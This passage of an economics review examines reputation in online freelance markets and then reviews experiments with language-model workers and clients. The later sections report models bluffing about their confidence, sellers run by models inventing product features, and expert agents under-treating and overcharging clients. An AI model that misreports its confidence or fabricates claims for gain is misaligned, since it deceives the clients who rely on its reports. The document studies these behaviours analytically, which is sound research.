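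The shift toward review scores was small, though. The link between an applicant's position on the list and callbacks grew by only 5%, and the link between position and job offers didn't change. Even before the tool, position was much more strongly linked to callbacks than tailoring was. At that time, a typical rise in tailoring was associated with a 0.65 percentage point higher chance of a callback, compared with 2.2 points for moving up by a tenth of the list. Afterward, the figures were 0.32 and 2.3 points.

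These figures compare the same worker's applications for different jobs. A worker's record changes little from one week to the next, but their position on the list depends on who else applies. The 5% rise may therefore reflect employers reading less of the list rather than trusting reviews more.

Galdin and Silbert found a much larger shift, from $27.96 to $46.24, perhaps because they looked a year later. The same doubt applies to their result, because employers see the order that the reputation score produces and some of the information behind it, but not the score itself. The average number of applications per job had also risen from 29 to 63, and an employer with more applications to read is more likely to stop near the top of the list, whatever they think of the ratings.

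If the value of a good record has risen by two-thirds, the threat of losing it should also be stronger. A returning cheat would have more to rebuild and could no longer speed this up by writing a careful application. Honest newcomers would face the same obstacle, and may now have to bid even lower to get their first reviews than they did in Cui's 2018 data, which predate this change.

### Did Upwork's clients stop valuing reputation?

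In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) seem to find the opposite on Upwork. They followed 49,610 workers and 2,259,060 contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they estimated a formula that uses four parts of a freelancer's profile to predict how much work they get. Three of these describe human capital: how workers present themselves, their credentials, and their reputation, which includes ratings, written feedback and badges. The fourth is the hourly rate.

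They then divided each prediction among the four parts and compared job categories more and less exposed to AI. After the release of ChatGPT, the demand credited to the three human-capital parts fell by 7.8% in translation, the most exposed category, relative to an unexposed one. Reputation alone accounted for a drop of 2.9%. The demand credited to price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the drop for the three human-capital parts reached 10.1% and the rise for price reached 1.8%. The 7.8% is a fall in predicted demand, not in how well profiles predict whom clients hire.

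Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI may be turning freelance work into a commodity. If clients expect AI to bring everyone's work to a similar standard, they have less reason to pay more for a better worker.

But the calculation could give this result even if clients valued good feedback as much as ever. Suppose clients need fewer translations. Translators' job titles, employment histories and past contracts all indicate their occupation, so the formula attributes their loss of work to self-presentation, credentials and reputation. The hourly rate is a much weaker indicator of occupation, so the formula attributes little of the loss to it.

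Demand in the most exposed category did fall by about 7%. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four parts had to add up to roughly this decline, and put more weight on how it divides among them. But all three human-capital parts contain text that reveals the occupation, so a general fall in demand for translators would produce an even split among them. The main formula also gives each part of the profile the same weight in every job category in a given quarter, so it can't show that clients hiring translators have come to care less about feedback than clients hiring photographers do.

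A second, more direct test compares workers with strong and weak profiles. Those with strong profiles get more contracts, but this gap narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the last year of data. The gap should narrow like this if clients care less about human capital.

Siddiq and Zhang measure demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, which is a problem because the same proportional loss counts for more when a worker starts with more contracts. A worker who goes from 10 contracts to 5 loses 0.61 on this scale, while one who goes from 2 to 1 loses only 0.41. If demand fell by the same proportion for everybody, the gap would therefore appear to narrow. Demand did fall more in exposed categories, so the scale could explain some or even all of the result.

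The same objection applies to the finding that work moved from expensive to cheap freelancers, because the expensive ones started with more contracts. That shift was also too small to distinguish from chance over the whole period. It became clear only in the last year, when it reached 7.9%.

### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies of generative AI differ in almost everything that could matter:

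| | Galdin and Silbert | Cui and colleagues | Siddiq and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and work | Freelancer.com, small coding jobs | Freelancer.com, PHP and internet marketing | Upwork, all categories |
| Period | January 2021 to July 2024 | January to September 2023 | January 2021 to March 2026 |
| Written applications | Worth 42% less to employers | Link with callbacks down 51% | Not in the data |
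| Past record | Worth 65% more | Link with callbacks up 5%, with offers unchanged | Demand credited to it down 2.9% |
| Price | Effect on hiring unchanged | Not tested for change | Demand credited to it up 1.1% |

Siddiq and Zhang had no data on written applications, so the studies don't disagree about them. Their self-presentation category covers the title, description and skills on a worker's profile, which change little from job to job.

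The Freelancer.com studies and Siddiq and Zhang's findings point in different directions on reputation, but they measure different things. The Freelancer.com studies compare people who applied for the same job and examine whom the employer chose. Siddiq and Zhang examine how work is spread across a whole market, including workers who never competed for the same job. Both results could occur together if employers relied more on ratings to choose among translators while hiring fewer translators overall.

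The findings on price could also both be right. In Galdin and Silbert's Freelancer.com data, a bid $10 lower helped an applicant about as much in 2024 as before ChatGPT. The clearest evidence that Upwork clients shifted toward cheaper workers comes from April 2025 onward, after those data end. AI improved a great deal in between, so clients may have started to see workers as interchangeable only later. Siddiq and Zhang also use the hourly rates workers had posted in March 2026 rather than what each client paid. Although they find that posted rates change little over time, a posted rate is a cruder measure than a bid for a particular job.

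The most reliable finding of the three studies is that writing has lost its value as a signal. Two teams found this using different measures of tailoring, and the loss began around the time the AI tools appeared. The evidence that reputation has gained value is weaker, since the order of the list could explain the apparent gain, and the evidence that reputation has lost value is even weaker.

### AI use that clients can't see

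Freelancer.com doesn't tell employers whether a worker used its writing tool, so employers have to be suspicious of every polished application, including those workers wrote themselves. In a simple model by Cui and colleagues, workers without access to AI lose jobs for this reason, and the most productive of them lose the most.

A worker's statement that they wrote their own application is weak evidence, because any applicant could say the same. A worker who admits to using AI is easier to believe, since the admission hardly flatters them, but they may lose the job if other applicants stay silent. Workers therefore have little incentive to disclose AI use unless the platform labels AI-written text.

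Even honest labels might not restore the signal, because knowing where a text came from doesn't supply the information that the worker's own writing would have contained. Cui and colleagues describe an experiment by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright in which applicants' use of AI made evaluators less accurate at picking good candidates, even though the evaluators knew who had used it.

Some of that information may remain in how workers use the tool. More than three-quarters of AI-written applications went out within a minute of the worker clicking the button. When a worker spent 3.5 minutes longer than usual, their chance of winning the job was 0.31 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average chance was 0.6%. But workers probably spend more time on jobs that suit them, which they would be more likely to win anyway, so the extra editing may not be the cause.

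The platform records also don't show whether workers used AI in the work they delivered. This matters more to a client than who wrote the application, because unchecked AI output can look like careful work.

### Why the records say little about effort or renewal

Platform records can hardly show whether workers take more care when they have more to lose, because they contain no measure of care on the job. Galdin and Silbert measured how long workers spent applying, before anyone had hired them. A five-star rating at the end of a job depends on the worker's ability, luck and the client's generosity, as well as on effort.

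A good reputation could predict good work because reputable workers are more able or because they work harder to protect their reputation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to observe how the same workers' effort changes when a good record becomes more valuable. The rise in the value of reputation on Freelancer.com could have allowed such a test, but Galdin and Silbert didn't run one. The share of awarded jobs that workers completed barely changed after ChatGPT, but completing a job is a low standard, and AI also made the work easier.

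The records are even less informative about renewal. More than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from workers who had never worked for that employer before. The data can miss rehiring because an employer who wants the same worker again has little reason to post the job publicly and read dozens of applications. Cui and colleagues removed jobs with only one bid because these were probably direct offers. As a result, all this evidence concerns the reputation that strangers can see, with almost nothing on the threat of losing a regular client.

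Another difficulty is that researchers see results only for the workers whom clients chose. Suppose a good application and a good record each raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, from a base of 50%. Half the applicants have a good application, half have a good record, and the two are unrelated. Clients hire only applicants with at least one of the two.

Everyone hired with a poor application must then have a good record, so they succeed 70% of the time. Those hired with a good application succeed 80% of the time, because half of them also have a good record. A researcher who couldn't see the records would conclude that a good application raises the success rate by only 10 percentage points, half the real effect.

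Galdin and Silbert have data on nearly everything the employer saw, which reduces this problem, although they couldn't read private messages between employers and applicants. They point out that the remaining bias would make applications look less informative than they were, so their estimate for the period before ChatGPT is probably too low. The bias is unlikely to explain why the link then disappeared, because employers were relying less on applications by 2024, which should have made it smaller.

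### Demand for freelancers in 2026

Upwork expects AI to reduce its business in the short term. It cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The new forecast assumes faster automation by AI and no improvement in the labor market. Upwork also blamed changes to Google search, which now sends it fewer new clients.

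OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, found that freelance projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours than other projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the report's main figures, which run to April 2026. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same line of work, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets seem to reflect bigger projects more than better pay.

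Bigger projects can give a client more power over a worker even if the hourly rate stays the same, because the worker has more to lose if a three-month contract ends early than if the client rejects a $60 job. But a freelancer with AI skills may quickly find another project.

Other freelancers may find it harder to replace a client. Before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert's coding sample had one job for every 2.8 workers who applied, compared with one for every 4.9 afterward. The number of jobs posted per month hardly changed, so the extra competition came from additional applicants, many of them newcomers who had never won a job on the platform. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers take more care when jobs are scarcer. Established freelancers may feel less of this pressure, because most of their new competitors have no record.

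## Experiments with language models as workers

Researchers who put a language model in the worker's role can choose what it stands to lose, which they can't do with platform records. They can also repeat the same situation thousands of times and record every answer. But a model has no bills to pay and often no memory of the client after a task ends. Describing future income in a prompt doesn't give the model a lasting interest in it.

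### Promising a model money

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. In some prompts they offered $0.50 for each correct answer, and in others they said there was no payment. The models got 68.6% of answers right with the offer and 68.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

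Belotti and colleagues say this is because a model has no effort to adjust, since the wording of a prompt doesn't change how the model computes an answer. That claim is too strong for models that reason before answering, which can reason for longer or stop sooner. But they had set reasoning to "high" where they could and capped each response at 2,048 tokens, so the models had little room to reason for longer. The experiment shows that promising money doesn't improve accuracy under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would cut corners if it could.

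In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models 240 times on 60 tasks typical of a personal assistant. Persuasive wording about incentives again had no detectable effect. Giving the agent more resources raised its success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su counts such allocations as incentives if the agent's later resources depend on its verified results. However, an agent that does better with more resources hasn't necessarily responded to an incentive. To show that it had, it would have to work harder now to get more resources later.

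Su argues that this requires an agent that keeps its identity, memory and record from one task to the next. Resetting the agent reduces its discount factor to zero, and in the condition for the Friday report, no amount of pay then makes it check the prices. Su supports this part of the argument with a mathematical model and a simulation, and the simulated agent responds to future rewards because that response is built into its formula.

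### Why an AI agent would overstate its confidence

Models may still respond to future income if they can work out how an answer now will affect it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that tells a client how likely it is to succeed before the client decides whether to hand over the task.

A finished task is worth $100 to the client. The client can do it alone for $50 worth of effort and always succeed, or pay the agent $10 whether or not the agent succeeds. Delegating is therefore the better choice if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. That chance is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and only the agent knows which kind it has. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one 20%.

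An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees over two rounds. The client doesn't know whether the agent is honest or whether it is capable. As in the models of bad reputation, a client who doesn't hire the agent never learns how it would have performed.

Fully honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. Suppose the client believes that every agent is honest. The client then takes a report of high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and attributes any failure to bad luck, which causes 15% of easy tasks to fail. A strategic agent can therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the $10 and lose no trust if the task fails. Strategic agents will do this, so the client's belief is wrong.

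How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much it would lose by failing. The agents that clients trust most have the least reason to be honest, because they are the most likely to keep that trust after a failure. If a client would still trust an agent after a failure, even knowing that strategic agents always bluff, the agent bluffs on every hard task, no matter how much it values the next round.

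If a failure would end the relationship, an agent that bluffs gains this round's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next fee. It bluffs on every hard task only if it puts more than about 46% of its weight on the current round. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. If it never bluffed, the client would excuse every failure, and the agent would then gain by bluffing. When the client starts at even odds on both the agent's honesty and its ability, a patient agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks in equilibrium.

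A strategic agent can also understate its confidence on an easy task, but it benefits only if the client treats low confidence as a better sign than high confidence. The client won't do this if it believes at least half of all agents are honest, because honest agents report high confidence only on easy tasks. If the client believes fewer than half are honest, there can be equilibria in which strategic agents call every easy task hard and some hard tasks easy.

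### How often the model bluffed

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, in the agent's role. They gave it the true chance of success, so a false report couldn't come from an error in estimating that chance. They also told it that it was a strategic, able agent and should maximize its total payoff. They asked for about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of client beliefs and weights on the two rounds. Before each report, the model generated an expected payoff for each of its two options.

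The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, all of which it knew it would probably fail. On easy tasks it almost always told the truth. The table shows the share of hard tasks on which it bluffed, for clients who trusted the agent enough to hire it:

| Weight on the current round | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation survives a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
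| Reputation survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| A failure ends the relationship: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| A failure ends the relationship: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

In both situations, the model bluffed more once the current fee mattered enough, so the prospect of losing the next fee seemed to restrain it. But it showed the same restraint when failure had no consequences for it. The close match with theory in the last two rows is also partly a coincidence of averaging. For a patient agent, theory predicts bluffing rates from 14% to 93% depending on the client's beliefs, but the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%.

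The model's stated payoffs suggest that it departed from the theory because it misjudged the client. When a client was certain to hire it after a confident report, it estimated the chance at only 68% on average. When the next fee was guaranteed, its estimate was less than half of that fee. It still pursued the fees fairly consistently. When its own estimates favored one report, it sent that report 95% of the time.

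The model's behavior also depended on how the researchers phrased the request, with the bluffing rate ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. When they asked only for a report, the model responded to the weight on the current round but hardly to the client's trust in its honesty. When they also asked it to predict the client's decision, it responded to the client's trust but hardly to the weight. If the model had a stable interest in future fees, its behavior should not depend so much on how the request is phrased.

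The model was also told to act strategically and given the goal of earning fees, so the experiment can't show that it would bluff without that goal. An operator who charges per task would have a reason to give the model that goal.

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of answering correctly. Arghal and colleagues asked it 478 different multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them several times, both on their own and as part of the game. Its average confidence rose from 82% outside the game to 86% in it, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. The researchers couldn't establish why accuracy fell.

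More seriously for a client, the model's confidence became a poorer guide to its accuracy in the game. The model was 28.5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong when asked plainly, but the difference fell to 13.9 points in the game. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time when asked plainly and 74% of the time in the game.

### What the client loses

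Arghal and colleagues calculated that a client who takes the agent's reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Most of this loss (71%) is due to lost information that no client could recover, so even a client who knew exactly how often the agent bluffs would lose about 48% of those gains.

A less able agent shows why this knowledge helps so little. If it bluffs as often as gpt-oss-120b did, it succeeds at only about 36% of the tasks it reports as easy, instead of 85%. A trusting client hires it and loses money, while a better-informed client refuses and misses out on the easy tasks the agent could have done cheaply.

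Greater ability reduces the damage but does not remove it. If all agents were strategic and fewer than 64% were able, a trusting client would do better without them. Even if all of these strategic agents were able, the client would still lose 36% of the possible gains.

All these figures for the client's losses depend on an assumption about the second round. The model chose a report only for the first round, and a formula stood in for the client. For the second round, Arghal and colleagues assumed that strategic agents claim high confidence on every task, as the theory predicts for a final round. About two-thirds of the 68% loss comes from that round. Since the model bluffed less than predicted in the first round, the assumption probably overstates the loss. The 56% bluffing rate and the mathematics results don't depend on this assumption.

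The calculations also assume that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When Arghal and colleagues tested this in 20 situations, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often after they told it that it was less able.

Real clients may punish less reliably than a formula does. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that repeated dealings hardly restrained dishonest models when the clients were also models, because those clients didn't enforce honesty.

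### A penalty based on noisy complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), thirty sellers run by language models write product listings over six rounds, all of which actually take place. Each model sees some of a product's true features and can add others, including invented ones. Invented features attract buyers, but misled buyers may complain, which lowers the seller's star rating and future sales. The platform can't check the claims, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

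The platform lowers a seller's rating *r*, measured from 0 to 1, by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the rate of complaints, *c* sets the overall severity, and τ is a threshold below which complaints don't count. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at about 7.5%. This protects honest sellers from bad luck, much as the review of four reports at a time protected careful workers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint.

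The term λ*r* makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for highly rated sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. The platform can't estimate this effect from complaints alone, so the size of λ depends on that assumption.

A seller who knows the threshold can lie just enough to stay below it. When Yang and colleagues told the models to try this, the models went far over the threshold, inventing 47% to 77% of the features they added.

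The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote, although they could see their ratings. They invented features much less often only when the researchers also inserted a note after a seller's rating fell. In the note, the researchers told the model to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them, but did not mention honesty. When the note stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 to 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. When the note appeared only after each fall, the models started inventing features again once their ratings recovered.

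Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest, because sellers who faced no penalty kept lying. But those sellers also never received the note. A neutral note sent at the same moments had no effect, so the original note's wording mattered. Yang and colleagues also mention that showing a version of the original note in every round made models honest even where lying carried no penalty. A simpler explanation is that the models followed the note's hint to reconsider their claims, and the penalty only determined when they received it.

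Some models did respond to a described penalty. Of six honesty instructions, only a warning about losing reputation helped much. When the models were under pressure to win sales, this warning reduced the fabrication rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the two open models stayed above 70%. Unlike an offer of $0.50 per correct answer, such a warning concerns behavior that the model can easily change.

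The penalty also protects buyers from sellers whose behavior never improves, because sellers with low ratings sell less.

### Competing on price and reputation

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) gave models a longer future to plan for in AI-Work, a simulated labor market that runs for 100 rounds with 16 jobs in each. In every round, a worker either bids for jobs or trains to improve a hidden skill. Better skill leads to better work, which raises the worker's public rating. Workers get the price they bid regardless of quality, so better work can raise their income only through later jobs.

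Eight models competed with one another and with two simple programs. One program specialized in certain tasks, and the other bid on the jobs with the largest budgets:

| Worker | Earnings | Average rating, out of 5 | Rounds spent training | Winning bid, share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | $727 | 3.34 | 2.9% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | $703 | 2.80 | 1.9% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | $649 | 3.06 | 5.6% | 78% |
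| Qwen3-235B | $587 | 2.90 | 10.9% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $494 | 3.36 | 13.0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | $458 | 3.05 | 6.0% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | $443 | 3.10 | 12.0% | 76% |
| Specialist program | $375 | 2.82 | 20.8% | 91% |
| Large-budget program | $284 | 3.33 | 11.1% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $212 | 2.68 | 0% | 86% |

The top earner, gpt-oss-120b, bid lower than every other worker and won 93% of its bids. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained far more and had the highest average rating, but earned about a third less. Chiu and colleagues' scoring rule partly explains this, because halving a bid makes up for a rating 37% lower, and the workers' average ratings differed by only 20%. But low bids alone don't explain high earnings, since GPT-5 earned the second most with bids similar to Gemini's.

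When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to the quality of the work, clients got better results in every version of the market they tried. The models also tended to train more, but this depended on how the rating system worked. When the researchers revealed the previous round's winning prices, winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget on average, and in the main comparison the models trained less.

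The same model could appear to plan for its future more or less depending on the prompt. Chiu and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-5 a prompt that told it to assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead. This copy won 14.3% of the market, compared with less than 10% for copies with standard prompts. When jobs became scarce, it trained in 25% of rounds, up from 9% in normal times.

AI-Work can't show whether a model would shirk. In the main experiments, the simulator determines the quality of each job from the worker's hidden skill, so a model that wins a job can't do it carelessly. The results concern only investment in future work.

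### Building trust with clients over a year

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a worker can earn more by staying with the same clients. Twelve models each completed three one-year runs of a simulated company. The company starts with $200,000 and eight employees and takes on tasks for six clients. Each completed task raises that client's trust, which unlocks better-paid tasks and reduces the work they require by up to half. It also slightly lowers the other clients' trust, so a company that spreads its work across all six builds little trust with any of them.

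The most successful models concentrated on one or two clients early on. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven of the 12 models ended the year with less than they started with.

Every model's prompt described how trust works, so the weaker models failed to act on an incentive they had been told about. The models also had to keep track of their clients using only their last 20 turns and any notes they had saved. Of the 30 sets of notes that He and colleagues classified, only six contained a list of preferred clients. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times a year, while Gemini 3 Flash made about two entries.

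A model's notes helped only if it followed them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time, although the prompt had recommended running several at once, and then accepted four tasks on the next turn. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

The models also had to avoid bad clients. About a third of the clients at least tripled the work after the company accepted a task, which made the deadline almost impossible to meet. These clients paid well, and half of the models took their tasks more often than if they had chosen at random. The three best models learned to recognize these clients from past failures and mostly stayed away from them, as workers used Turkopticon to avoid clients who refused to pay.

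Trust in YC-Bench is only a number that rises with each completed task. Clients don't assess how carefully the work was done, and the company can't gain by doing it badly. Success therefore shows that a model can recognize and protect a valuable relationship, but not that it would resist a temptation to exploit one.

### Newer models and longer memories

All these models are less capable than the best models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The confidence and complaint experiments used small or older models, which are furthest behind. The leading models in YC-Bench date from early 2026 and are closer.

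Greater capability could make a worker model either more reliable or more manipulative. A model that plans better should keep good clients more easily, as the best ones did in YC-Bench. But gpt-oss-120b bluffed less than would have benefited it, apparently because it underestimated how much the client trusted it. A model with the same goal and a better understanding of the client would bluff more, unless its training made it refuse. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues that is consistent with this. Models chose how much costly effort to make, and their behavior came closer to the theory's predictions when they deliberated more.

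Agents are also starting to keep their memories. Su describes personal agents such as OpenClaw and Manus that retain files or carry out long tasks for the same user. But according to Su, these products don't let an agent earn or lose resources through verified results. The user chooses the agent's permissions and pays for its computing power, regardless of how well it has performed.

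## Experiments with language models as clients

The wholesaler could also let an AI agent choose the worker, read the Friday report and decide whether to order another. The threat of losing future work then depends on the agent carrying it out. Some AI clients fail to do so, like the Ghanaian clients in Davies and Fafchamps's experiment.

### Clients who shop on price

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub recreated the market for expert services that Dulleck and colleagues had studied with people. GPT-5.1 played all four experts and all four clients for 16 rounds. Each round, a client has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client,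 and a client who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

Experts under-treat when they give the cheap treatment for a big problem, over-treat when they give the expensive one for a small problem, and overcharge when they give the cheap treatment but bill for the expensive one. Erlei and Meub gave the experts no goal, or told them to care only about their own payoff, about fairness towards the client, or about the total payoff of both. In the markets without reputation, they shuffled the experts' labels every round. In the markets with reputation, each client could recognize the experts and remember its own dealings with them.

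| Experts' goal | Under-treatment, without and with reputation | Overcharging | Over-treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, then 87% | 62%, then 100% | 0%, then 0% |
| Own payoff | 100%, then 100% | 99%, then 95% | 0%, then 0% |
| Fairness | 2%, then 5% | 4%, then 21% | 26%, then 25% |
| Total payoff | 6%, then 3% | 7%, then 7% | 9%, then 32% |
| Human experts | 73%, then 64% | 79%, then 62% | 8%, then 10% |

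The experts' goal mattered far more than reputation, which had mixed effects. Experts without a goal under-treated less when clients could recognize them, but overcharged more. These results cover only the clients an expert treated. When Erlei and Meub also counted what experts would have done to clients who went elsewhere, reputation slightly reduced both under-treatment and overcharging.

The clients had unusually good evidence of under-treatment. The expensive treatment always works, so an unsolved problem proves that the expert under-treated. Yet almost every client visited an expert from about the fourth round onward, once prices had fallen. An expert who always under-treats solves half of all problems, so visiting one is better than staying away only if the price is below 3.4. When clients could recognize experts, they paid an average of 4.1 to those who cared only about their own payoff.

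Erlei and Meub conclude that the clients didn't enforce honesty and reacted mainly to prices. They infer this from the persistent fraud and the clients' losses, rather than from how often a cheated client went back to the same expert. Switching experts would also have achieved little when all four cheated.

The low prices made honesty less profitable than cheating, as Klein and Leffler's argument about price premiums predicts. Honest treatment costs an expert 4 on average, so at a price of 4.1 an honest expert earns about 0.1 per visit. Under-treating a single big problem saves 4, while even 15 more visits would earn an honest expert less than 2, so an expert has little reason to fear losing a client who haggles the price down that far.

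Everyone also knew which round was the last, so in theory selfish experts should cheat in every round. But people in the original experiment knew this too, and reputation still reduced their overcharging.

The effects on income are less reliable than the fraud rates. Erlei and Meub report that reputation reduced the four clients' total income from $160 to $55 when experts cared about their own payoff, but raised it from $103 to $184 when experts had no goal. Most of this seems to come from differences in the share of visiting clients who had small problems. The reported prices, incomes and fraud rates imply that this share was 69% without reputation and 48% with it when experts were selfish, and 63% without and 73% with it when they had no goal. If the share had been 50% in every market, reputation would have lowered the value of a visit to clients from 1.05 to 0.89 with selfish experts,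 and raised it from 0.35 to 1.04 with experts who had no goal. All four values are below the 1.6 that clients could get by staying away.

GPT-5.1 was also a gullible customer in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine business built by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Futurism quotes the company as saying that the model had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". In one case, the model paid a supplier before receiving the order specification.

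### Clients who cut the pay for bad work

AI clients were much stricter in Diagon, a simulated market of 25 agents from five model families described in *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026). Each agent receives two tasks per round, must offer both to the others, and can bid for theirs. The winning bidder chooses how strong a model to use and how long it should reason, so effort has a real cost. The client then inspects the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the bid. The payment goes on both agents' public records.

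Clients paid an average of 98% for work that passed every test and 59% for work that failed completely. They couldn't see the test scores, so they had to judge the output themselves. A client who cared only about money in the current round would always have paid half.

Liu and colleagues call any payment below 95% of the full amount a dispute. Clients disputed 42% of the 1,957 jobs. They disputed 14% of jobs with adequate work, meaning a test score of at least 0.5. These figures imply that they disputed about 83% of jobs with inadequate work. They made more mistakes with middling work, disputing between 41% and 65% of jobs that scored from 0.3 to 0.7.

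Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.16 between quality and payment for work scoring below half. This is weak evidence of poor judgment, because 90% of that work scored zero, so its quality varied little.

Clients running on GLM-4.7 Flash underpaid for about 17% of adequate work, compared with 2% for those running on GPT-5.4 nano. Clients that underpaid had slightly worse records than others, and so did the workers they underpaid.

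The penalties didn't visibly improve the work, since the dispute rate stayed about the same over 24 rounds. Some workers may have been trying but unable to do better. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to be honest, disputes increased, which they count as a worse outcome. But a client who honestly refuses full pay for poor work is doing what the theory requires, so a higher dispute rate is bad only if the extra disputes are unjustified.

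Agents increasingly hired agents that had also hired them. Liu and colleagues compare the share of these two-way relationships, about 65% for DeepSeek's agents, with a chance level of roughly 8%. That chance level is about right for a single round, in which 50 tasks could connect at most 50 of 600 possible client–worker pairs. Over a whole run, more than 300 of those pairs traded, so chance would make a large share of relationships two-way. If the 65% covers the whole run, it is weak evidence of loyalty. With about 650 jobs per run, the pairs that traded did so only about twice on average.

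An agent's average payment record correlated with its final wealth at 0.44. The record combines what an agent paid as a client with what it received as a worker, and receiving more money makes an agent richer directly, so the correlation doesn't establish that clients who pay fairly prosper because good workers seek them out. Model prices could also contribute to the correlation, because thinking cost about 13 times as much with Claude Haiku 4.5 as with the cheapest model, and Haiku's agents tended to have both worse records and less wealth.

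### When models stop checking

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much a model pays to check its teammates. Four agents each solve one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes a room when one of them submits all four answers correctly. An agent can pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong answer, but if nobody submits anything, it eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that sets when it makes mistakes.

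Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games:

| Checks per game | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

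The four more capable models cut their checks on the whole team by roughly 60% to 85% when the scripted partner was always right. Chen's figures imply that only about 4% to 29% of that reduction, depending on the model, came from fewer checks on the scripted partner. Most of it came from fewer checks on copies of the model itself, so the models may have learned that the team's routine worked rather than that one partner was reliable.

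How a model responds to failure is better evidence of whether it judges partners individually. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved similarly, while the two Claude models kept spreading their checks across the team. Trust generally returned more slowly than it had formed, and after ten reliable games most models were still checking more than they would have with a partner that had never failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, since one early failure made no difference to how much it checked.

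Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two failures in a row, but 24% after two failures four games apart. The timing of the failures shouldn't matter if the partner's reliability is fixed. If reliability can change, the client should aim more of its checks at the partner in the second case, because the last failure came later.

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but survived only 44% of the games in which the partner sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition.

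### How close the models come to the recommended rules

In the models of optimal checking, a client should stop checking once it is confident enough, and the more capable language models in Chen's game do this. But their partner was scripted, so it couldn't exploit this by becoming careless, as the worker in the inspection game does. The language models also couldn't dismiss the partner, so the game didn't test termination.

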